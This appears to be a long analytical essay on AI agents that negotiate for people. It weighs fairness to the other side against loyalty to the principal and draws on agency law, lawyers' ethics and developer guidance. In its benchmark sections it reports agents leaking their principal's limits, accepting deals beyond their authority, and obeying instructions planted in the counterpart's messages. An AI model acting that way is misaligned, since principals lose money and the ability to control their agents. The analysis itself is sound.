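The repeat player writes the standard contract and asks for the security deposit. It can lobby for favorable laws, quietly settle cases that might set a bad precedent, and fight those likely to set a good one. Someone with a single claim has good reason to give up a good precedent for more money now. *Do the "Haves" Still Come Out Ahead?* (Grossman, Macaulay and Kritzer, 1999) gives the example of firms that put an arbitration clause in the fine print and then choose the arbitrator and the procedure.

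A company that deploys an AI negotiator makes similar choices before the first message, such as how many rounds to allow, who names the first price and when an offer becomes binding. These details can matter a great deal, as posting the first price seems to have for o3 in Bergemann and colleagues' tournament. The company can also restrict customers' own agents, as eBay does. If the courier's settlements included a confidentiality clause, claimants couldn't compare offers, and only the courier would know what its test had found.

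### Who pays for a refusal

The courier offers $180 because 70% of claimants accept it. If fewer than about 57% accepted, and the additional people who refused would still take $240, the agent would save money by offering everyone $240. Later claimants who would have settled for $180 would then each get $60 more.

No claimant has a selfish reason to refuse an offer just to raise later ones. Someone who would give up $200 to avoid the tribunal loses $80 by refusing $180, and one refusal barely changes the acceptance rate. The benefit goes to people who lose parcels next year. Economists call this a free-rider problem, because each person does best by accepting while others refuse. Each acceptance also gives the agent more evidence that $180 is enough.

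Galanter's main remedy was to organise one-shotters. Advicenow's *Why the "haves" come out ahead* summarises his argument that groups that can act together improve their strategic position, and that such organising is the reform most likely to lead to others. Grossman and colleagues add that a one-shotter can borrow many of a repeat player's advantages from an organisation or a lawyer who regularly handles similar cases. Galanter had heard that lawyers for injured motorists share information, so that past settlements work somewhat like precedents.

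A widely used AI assistant could do the same job. If a fifth of the courier's claimants used one assistant, and it refused $180 for all of them, acceptance would fall to 56% and the courier would do better to offer $240. The first users to refuse would still bear the cost, unless the assistant's provider compensated them or convinced the courier in advance that the assistant would refuse. Sharing an assistant can also hurt its users. If the courier learns that the assistant usually accepts $120, it will offer all of them $120.

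Nowak, Page and Sigmund (2000), in *Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game*, show how responders can gain from a reputation for refusing low offers. They simulated 100 players, each with a usual offer and a minimum they would accept. Every player took each role about 50 times per generation, and strategies that earned more became more common, with small random changes. Offers and minimums both fell close to zero when players knew nothing about earlier deals, but rose to nearly half the amount being split when enough players heard about each accepted offer. Proposers in this second version offered a responder no more than the lowest amount they knew that responder had accepted, so accepting a low offer led to more low offers.

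Responders had to play again, but not necessarily with the same player. Refusing an offer therefore wouldn't benefit someone who loses one parcel in ten years, but it could benefit an assistant that handles thousands of claims, if couriers can recognise it.

### What customers can find out

A firm would like customers to hear about its refusals but not its concessions, which reviews and pooled records can reveal. Manchon and two co-authors describe a test from December 2025 in which Consumer Reports and Groundwork Collaborative had 437 volunteers order an identical list of groceries through Instacart. The volunteers saw four different prices for a dozen eggs from a single Safeway store in Washington, ranging from $3.99 to $4.79. Instacart replied that its price tests were small, assigned prices at random and did not use personal data. It stopped the tests less than two weeks after the findings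 came out.

Publicity worked quickly in that case, but someone first had to organise hundreds of purchases. Negotiated deals are harder to compare than eggs because the goods, deadlines and conversations all differ. Testers would need to give an agent matched cases, such as identical lost parcels, and change one detail at a time.

Once a pattern is public, the repeat player has more to lose, like Anderson and Simester's retailer, whose customers ordered less after seeing that they had overpaid. A one-shotter, as Galanter notes, can fight without fear of reprisal in the next deal. A claimant willing to spend three evenings on a $300 parcel threatens the courier's budget, provided the agent predicts that they will. One-shotters have less protection when the firm has no competitors, since customers who resent the pattern can't go elsewhere.

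### Judging the policy or the deal

The best reason to judge an AI negotiator by its policy towards all its counterparts is that the people responsible chose the policy, and most of them never saw the individual deals. A single settlement at $180 is weak evidence of such a choice, since the claimant may have been in a hurry or the parcel may already have been damaged. But if the courier settles thousands of claims at $180 after testing how little people would take, somebody there decided on that amount.

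Small losses also become visible this way. Few claimants would complain about losing $60, but the losses of everyone who accepts $180 add up to about $400,000 a year. An auditor wouldn't need to ask claimants about their reservation values. The auditor could use the same acceptance rates the agent uses to decide how low to go, and roughly estimate how much of the surplus claimants keep.

But a policy can look fair on average while treating some people badly. If the courier paid half the claimants $60 and the other half $300, the average would still be $180. A lie told to one claimant in a thousand would hardly affect any statistic. The courier could defend random offers as a lottery with equal chances for all, but when people accept some lotteries as fair, they usually know they are taking part in one.

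Policy-level evaluation also depends on which cases the evaluator groups together. A courier could report one average for all its claims and hide that people who write poor English get less. Claimants can't do this evaluation themselves, because the courier holds the records.

These objections count more against using averages than against judging the whole policy. An auditor could check what the worst-treated tenth of claimants received and whether similar claims got similar offers. Rules of conduct should still apply to every conversation, since a claimant who was deceived has a complaint even if everyone else was treated well. But it is better to judge the division of the money across the whole policy, because a single claimant can't tell whether $180 was a considered response to their case or the lowest figure most people would take.

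## Whether fairness to the other side betrays the principal

People with lost parcels would gain if the courier's agent offered more than the minimum most of them will accept, but the extra money would come from the courier, the agent's own principal. The car sale raises the same difficulty. Suppose the seller's agent could get $9,600 for the car, which is $1,600 of the $2,000 surplus, but settles for $9,000 because an equal split seems fair. The agent has given away $600 that would have gone to the seller.

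Even a generous seller could object to an agent that lowers the price for the buyer's sake without being asked. A seller who wants to do the buyer a favour can offer a discount themselves, and the buyer will know whom to thank. When the agent makes that decision, the seller pays for a favour they didn't choose and may never hear about it.

### What an agent owes under the law

The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) sets out the American legal rules on what agents owe their principals, the people they act for. An agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the job. Most of the specific rules about loyalty concern agents who serve themselves or somebody else. For example, an agent may not take a secret commission, or represent the other side without the principal's consent.

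An AI agent that sells the car for $9,000 has taken no commission but has favoured the buyer at the seller's expense. Whether this is disloyal depends on what the seller asked for. The Institute's previous version, from 1958, required an agent hired to sell something to take reasonable care to get the terms that best serve the purposes the principal has made known. Selling for $9,000 falls short of that duty if the seller said "as much as you can get". But if the seller said "My neighbour wants it, so find a price we'll both be happy with", an agent that pushed the neighbour up to $9,600 would be disloyal.

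The duty therefore requires the agent to serve the principal's purposes, but leaves the division of the surplus to the principal's instructions. A principal can also consent to conduct that would otherwise be disloyal, provided the agent has disclosed the facts that matter. If a seller picks an app that openly advertises even splits, and understands that this may cost a few hundred dollars, the seller has no grounds for complaint when the app splits the surplus evenly. The same split would betray a seller who chose the app because it promised the best price.

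These duties don't legally bind a program. According to a comment in the 2006 Restatement, a computer program can't be a legal agent and is only an instrument of the person using it. A disappointed seller would have to bring any complaint against the company behind the software, probably under contract or consumer law. The duties are still useful as a specification, because developers can test whether a program meets them.

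### Testing software for loyalty

SovereignNegotiation-Bench, the benchmark Liu used to measure the effect of revealing a limit, automatically checks five of the duties: loyalty, obedience to the authority granted, confidentiality, candour and diligence. A negotiation counts as a *faithful success* if the agent breaches none of the first three and reaches the right result, which is a deal within its instructions if one is possible and no deal otherwise.

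The simulated principal sets two figures. The agent may accept any offer at or above the higher figure on its own, must ask before accepting one between the two, and must never go below the lower. The car seller might let the agent accept $9,000 or more without asking, but require it to check before accepting anything from $8,000 up to $9,000.

Liu tested 17 models that anyone can download on 205 situations, with seven counterpart tactics each. The best model was faithful 75% of the time and the worst 6%, compared with 92% for a simple program that followed careful rules. Of the deals the models made, 48% breached at least one of the three duties. The models seldom went below the principal's limit, and 15 of the 17 did so in at most 6% of negotiations. A more common failure was telling the other side what the limit was. In a dispute over an internet bill, the company offered a $140 credit.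 The best model asked for $165 but mentioned that its client needed at least $145, and the client got $145.

A rule-based agent that never conceded also scored badly. It drove the counterpart away in 97% of its negotiations and was faithful in only 13%, mostly when walking away happened to be right.

The best model won 32% of the available gain on average, while the careful rules won 70%. That 38-point gap is larger than the 30% of the surplus that the fair agent gave away in the car sale. The comparison is rough, because Liu wrote the careful rules knowing how the scenarios were built, and the counterpart is harsher than most. But a principal worried about losing money should probably worry about clumsy bargaining before generosity. That doesn't justify deliberate generosity, and the benchmark doesn't test whether such generosity is disloyal, because its loyalty check covers only the limit.

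### How far lawyers may go for a client

Lawyers are the closest human precedent, since they bargain for other people under written rules. Rule 4.1 of the American Bar Association's *Model Rules of Professional Conduct*, which most states have adopted in some form, forbids lawyers from knowingly making a false statement of material fact or law to a third person. The official comment allows some bluffing, on the grounds that negotiators, by convention, don't ordinarily treat estimates of value, or claims about what settlement a party would accept, as statements of material fact.

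A lawyer selling the car may therefore say that the client won't take less than $9,000, even if the client would take $8,000. That permission doesn't extend to inventing a rival bidder. In *Beavers v. Lamplighters Realty* (1976), an Oklahoma appeals court let a house buyer sue over an estate agent's false claim about another purchaser. Lawyers generally don't have to volunteer facts that hurt their client, unless silence would help the client commit a crime or fraud. These rules don't govern how the parties divide the surplus.

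Alvin Rubin, a federal judge in Louisiana, wanted the legal profession to go further. In *A Causerie on Lawyers' Ethics in Negotiation* (1975), he proposed that a lawyer must act honestly and in good faith, and may not accept a result that is unconscionably unfair to the other party. The second rule covers the outcome as well as the conduct, but it is modest. Courts use "unconscionable" for terms too one-sided to enforce. A price of $9,600 for a car that sells elsewhere for $8,800 is far from that, so an agent that followed Rubin's rule could still take the extra $600.

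A 1980 draft of the American Bar Association's Model Rules would have required lawyers to be fair to the other participants in a negotiation and forbidden them to make agreements that a court would hold unconscionable. The Association dropped both requirements before adopting the rules in 1983. Opponents thought "fair" was too vague a standard for disciplining lawyers, and they didn't want lawyers to withhold lawful gains from their own clients. The law professor James J. White also pointed out in 1980 that lawyers negotiate in private, so breaches would rarely come to light. Scrupulous lawyers would then obey a strict rule while others ignored it, and the scrupulous lawyers' clients would get worse deals.

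White's objection is weaker for software, which can log every message. The complaint about vagueness is just as strong, because the Nash and egalitarian solutions can divide the same gains differently. Software also differs from lawyers in scale. A client who dislikes one lawyer's scruples can hire another, but a single company's model may represent millions of people, and its standard for a fair share would affect all of them at once.

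The lawyers' rules allow for fairness in a different way. Under a comment on the duty of diligence, a lawyer need not press for every advantage a client might gain, and another rule lets lawyers raise moral considerations when they give advice. A lawyer can tell the car seller that $9,600 seems hard on this buyer, but the client still decides whether to accept a settlement.

*Spaulding v. Zimmerman* (1962), a Minnesota case, shows the danger of not asking clients what they want. David Spaulding was injured in a car crash, and a doctor who examined him for the defence found a life-threatening aneurysm that his own doctors had missed. The defence lawyers kept quiet and settled for $6,500. After Spaulding learned of the aneurysm, the courts reopened the settlement, but only because he had been a minor when a judge approved it. They did not hold that the lawyers had owed him the truth during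 the negotiation. Roger Cramton and Lori Knowles re-examined the case in 1998 and concluded that the lawyers had apparently never asked their clients whether to tell him. One of those clients had driven the car Spaulding was riding in and may well have wanted him to know. The lawyers were apparently guessing at what their clients wanted, so their silence may not have been loyal.

### Wrongs a principal cannot authorise

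Arthur Applbaum, a political philosopher, doubts that professional roles excuse as much as professionals think. *Ethics for Adversaries* (1999) examines the career of Charles-Henri Sanson, the executioner of Paris, who served Louis XVI and then the revolutionary government, for which he beheaded the king. Applbaum argues that Sanson's killings were still killings, even if he could also describe them as doing his job. Likewise, someone misled by a lawyer is still misled if the profession calls it advocacy.

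If Applbaum is right, a principal can give an agent only the permissions they already have. A seller who may not invent a rival bidder doesn't gain the right to do so by using an agent. So an agent that refuses to tell that lie doesn't deny the seller anything they were entitled to, even if the lie would have earned $500.

The equal split is harder to defend this way. Taking $9,600 is wrong for the agent only if it would be wrong for the seller, and most people think a private seller may accept a good price. Kahneman and colleagues' respondents disapproved of the landlord who charged a trapped tenant more, which suggests that people would object if the price were high only because the buyer's old car had just broken down. Applbaum's argument can therefore support a ban on lying, and perhaps one on exploiting distress, but in an ordinary sale it lets the seller keep the $600.

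### Guessing what the principal would do

Another defence of the fair agent is that the seller would not have taken everything when bargaining in person. Some evidence supports this, since people share money in dictator games and some participants in Project Deal told their agents to be nice to colleagues. An agent that copied its principal's restraint would represent that person more accurately than one that ignored it.

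But an agent can't tell from an average what this seller wants, and agents are not yet good at working out individual preferences. In Project Swap, the book-trading experiment from September 2026, Anthropic had each participant chat with Claude for about five minutes and rank ten books. When the agent ranked the same books, it agreed with its principal on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. Anthropic found that the market fell short mainly because agents knew too little about the people they represented, and less because of how they traded. An agent that can't reliably tell which book its principal prefers has little basis for deciding that the principal would like to give a stranger $600.

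An agent that presumes its principal would consent to fairness is guessing, but so is one that assumes the principal wants every last dollar, as the lawyers did in Spaulding's case. The weakness of presumed consent is therefore mostly a reason to ask the principal what they want.

### If every agent were fair

A seller today may be a buyer next month, which suggests that everyone might gain if all agents were fair. Suppose two fair agents split the car's $2,000 surplus evenly, getting $1,000 each. When a harsh agent meets a fair one, the harsh agent gets $1,600 and the fair one gets $400. Two harsh agents reach a deal only half the time, splitting the surplus evenly when they do, so each gets $500 on average. Everyone then gets twice as much on average if all agents are fair as they would if all were harsh.

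Each principal still does better with a harsh agent. Switching to one gains the principal $600 if the other side is fair and $100 if it is harsh. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and one principal's restraint doesn't solve it. Universal fairness helps only because harsh agents lose sales. If they never lost any, someone who bought as often as they sold would average $1,000 whether all agents were fair or all were harsh.

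An agent could instead split evenly with counterparts that do the same and bargain hard with the rest. Once most agents follow this policy, a harsh agent can expect only $500 from them while they get $1,000 from each other, so its principal has no reason to keep using it. The policy is also easier to reconcile with loyalty, because the principal gets something in return for the agent's restraint. It works only if an agent can recognise which counterparts are fair, and harsh agents have a strong incentive to pose as fair.

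Fair offers might also earn the seller more, because buyers refuse them less often. If buyers always accept $9,000, asking for $9,600 earns more only when more than 62.5% of them accept it. Some buyers do refuse often enough to make $9,000 the better price, but the evidence on first offers suggested that ambitious openings lose only about one sale in ten. If the fair price is the most profitable one, charging it doesn't betray the seller. But once the agent learns that a particular buyer will pay $9,600, the risk of refusal is no longer a reason to ask for less.

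### Gifts to the richer side

An equal split ignores who needs the money. In the courier example, any settlement between $170 and $360 benefits both the claimant and the courier, and an equal split of the gains would set it at $265. If the claimant's AI agent could get $330 but settles for $265 out of fairness, it transfers $65 from someone who lost a parcel to a company that handles 10,000 claims a year.

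The midpoint would still be useful to this claimant as a minimum. Someone who would otherwise have taken the courier's $180 gains $85 if their agent holds out for $265 and gets it. The claimant loses only when the agent treats the fair share as a maximum. A weaker principal has good reason to want an agent that insists on a fair share and accepts more if it can get it, though if both sides' agents did this, neither would volunteer a concession beyond the midpoint.

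One could instead tell the agent to be generous only to people poorer than its principal. The agent would then need to know both parties' finances, and a buyer would have a reason to claim to be poor. A cruder rule would have the agent bargain less hard with private individuals than with companies. This rule needs much less information, but it would treat a struggling corner shop as harshly as a retail chain.

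### Would users switch to harsher agents?

If fair agents earn less, users may abandon them, and a developer that builds one will lose customers without making the market fairer. The strength of this pressure depends on how much an agent gains by being harsh, which Project Swap measured. The project involved 201 Anthropic employees, according to Colliander (2026) in *AI ska förhandla din lön*, an article in the Swedish business paper Realtid. Half the agents were told to be ruthless, and the other half were told to also see that everyone got a book they liked. The ruthless agents scored 0.02 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. Upgrading an agent from Haiku to Opus improved its results six times as much.

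凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how some of the cooperative agents deliberately accepted books that their principals had ranked lower, so that every agent could bring one home. An employee who got a lower-ranked book could accuse the agent of betrayal, because the agent was following instructions that the researchers had written and the employee had not necessarily agreed to the sacrifice. The sacrifices were apparently small on average. People were also giving away books they no longer wanted, among colleagues, so the result may not carry over to negotiations over a salary or a house.

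On these figures, a user who wants better terms would gain more by paying for a better model than by choosing a harsher one. Many users may not look closely at either. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, economists who study markets for AI agents, describe users as trading the quality of decisions against the effort they save, and someone who delegates to save effort is unlikely to compare agents first. But a company's purchasing department that compares two agents over thousands of contracts will notice a difference of 2%, so the pressure to be harsh should be greatest on agents that bargain for firms.

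### What developers tell their models

Anthropic uses *Claude's Constitution* (2026) in training to describe how its models should behave. The document distinguishes Claude's principals from non-principals, which are the other people and programs in a conversation, and says Claude should still care about the wellbeing of non-principals who are human. In a negotiation, for example, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party without representing that party's interests.

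This is a standard of conduct, and it doesn't require Claude to leave the buyer any particular share. But it is stricter about bluffing than the lawyers' rule. Under the constitution, Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it interacts with, and this includes white lies and false impressions created with true statements. Claude may decline to reveal the car seller's limit, but it may not claim, as a lawyer could, that the seller won't go below $9,000 when the seller would take $8,000.

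Principals who use such an agent give up a tactic that many of them would use themselves. They may lose little by this. In the PieArena experiments, lying was associated with only a slightly larger share of the surplus, though that result covered all kinds of lies.

"Considerate" is harder to define. If an agent charges $9,900 to a buyer with a broken-down car but is polite and truthful throughout, it is unclear whether it has been considerate. Anthropic deliberately leaves such cases to the model's judgment. *Claude's new constitution* says that firm rules make a model's actions more predictable and easier to test but can work badly in situations nobody anticipated, and it reserves absolute rules for a few high-stakes matters. A rule that every deal must split the surplus equally would have this weakness. But a seller who relies on the model's judgment can't know beforehand how much it will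 concede.

OpenAI addresses the matter by setting out who may give the model instructions. Its *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) combines fixed rules with defaults that users or developers can override, because OpenAI doesn't expect the defaults to suit everyone. A preference for even splits would fit naturally among the defaults, so a seller could switch it off. OpenAI also warns that an assistant may pursue the wrong goal because it is misaligned, misunderstands the task or is misled by a third party. Third parties are a particular danger in negotiation because the counterpart often gains by misleading the agent. In Liu's tests, models followed an instruction planted in the counterpart's message in 5% to 57% of the negotiations that contained one.

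In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI argues against training models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, because it would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This is a fair objection to a developer deciding by itself that every buyer deserves half. But assuming that a seller who hasn't said otherwise wants the highest price is not neutral either. If one company's model represents a large share of sellers, that default also affects what a large share of buyers pay.

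Developers are still working this out. In October 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was consulting law firms about how its agents should negotiate. According to Colliander's account of that report, the company wanted to learn how lawyers push their client's case while respecting that the result should be reasonable. It was considering how often an agent should check with its principal, and how suspicious it should be of other AI agents without becoming "paranoid". It had also explored having users sign a document confirming the agent's task and the rules it must follow. 凤凰网 adds that Anthropic was studying "negotiation norms" for models dealing with each other, and that the company declined to comment.

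Conditional fairness would need shared norms of this kind, since an agent could then show a counterpart which rules it follows. The signed document would help answer the charge of betrayal, because a principal who has signed the rules has consented to them. That consent would count for less if principals didn't read the document, and people often accept online terms and conditions without reading them.

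### Three defaults

A developer must decide what the agent does when the seller has said only "get me a good deal". The agent can maximise the price unless told otherwise, be fair unless told otherwise, or ask first. The table shows the car's price under each arrangement, assuming that the agent could get $9,600 and that the seller never changes a setting but answers direct questions.

| Arrangement | Seller who wants the most money | Seller who would rather split evenly |
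|---|---|---|
| Maximise unless told otherwise | $9,600 | $9,600, so the buyer pays $600 more than the seller wanted |
| Be fair unless told otherwise | $9,000, so the seller loses $600 | $9,000 |
| Ask first | $9,600 | $9,000 |

The two mistakes cost the same, but an agent that maximises against the seller's wishes costs the buyer money, while one that is fair against the seller's wishes costs the seller, who unlike the buyer can change the agent's settings. The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued in 1989 that the law should sometimes presume terms that the better-informed party would not want, to make that party speak up. They called this a penalty default. A fair default would work the same way, because sellers who want every dollar would have to say so, and would then find it harder to use the agent as a moral buffer.

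That works only for principals who notice what they are losing, and Project Deal's participants hardly noticed when they had the weaker model. Most households won't check the setting, though companies will. If every agent came with a fair default, household agents would soon be splitting evenly with company agents switched to maximise, and in the earlier example the household would get $400 while the company got $1,600. A fair default is easier to defend for an agent that a company uses to bargain with its customers than for one that a customer uses to bargain with a company.

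Maximising by default fits the duty of loyalty better, since an agent with no other instructions should pursue its principal's benefit. One practical weakness is that few sellers have thought about what getting "the most money" involves. A seller may want $9,600 and still be appalled to learn that the agent got it by dragging out the talks until the buyer had to start a new job without a car.

Lawyers ask their clients first, and Anthropic did a version of this in Project Deal when Claude interviewed people about prices and negotiating style. Asking answers the charge of betrayal most directly, because a seller who has chosen $9,000 can't complain about getting it. It takes Liu's agents one turn out of ten, but it also takes effort from the principal, and a person who must answer a dozen questions to sell a lamp may prefer to sell it without help.

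What the agent asks about also matters. Telling agents to be tough or kind made little difference in either of Anthropic's experiments, whereas the patience figures in Liang and Xu's prompts changed the division a great deal. Sellers should therefore probably give their agents specific amounts. Liu's principals set only the figures that protect them from a low price, but a seller could add a third figure for a high one. The agent might accept anything from $9,000 to $9,500 on its own, and ask before taking less or more. If the buyer offered $9,600, the seller would then decide whether to take it all or turn some of it down.

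The developer should enforce these bands in ordinary code. The models in Liu's tests exceeded their authority in 2% to 23% of negotiations, either by accepting a deal without asking or by sharing a protected document. When the principal tightened the limit during the talks, 13% of the subsequent deals met the old limit but not the new one. Liu tried a check written in code on one model, and it stopped nearly all the unauthorised deals, but it did not stop agents from revealing their principal's limit in conversation.

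If the buyer's $9,600 offer expires in an hour and the seller can't be reached, the agent can propose $9,500, the highest price the seller has already approved.
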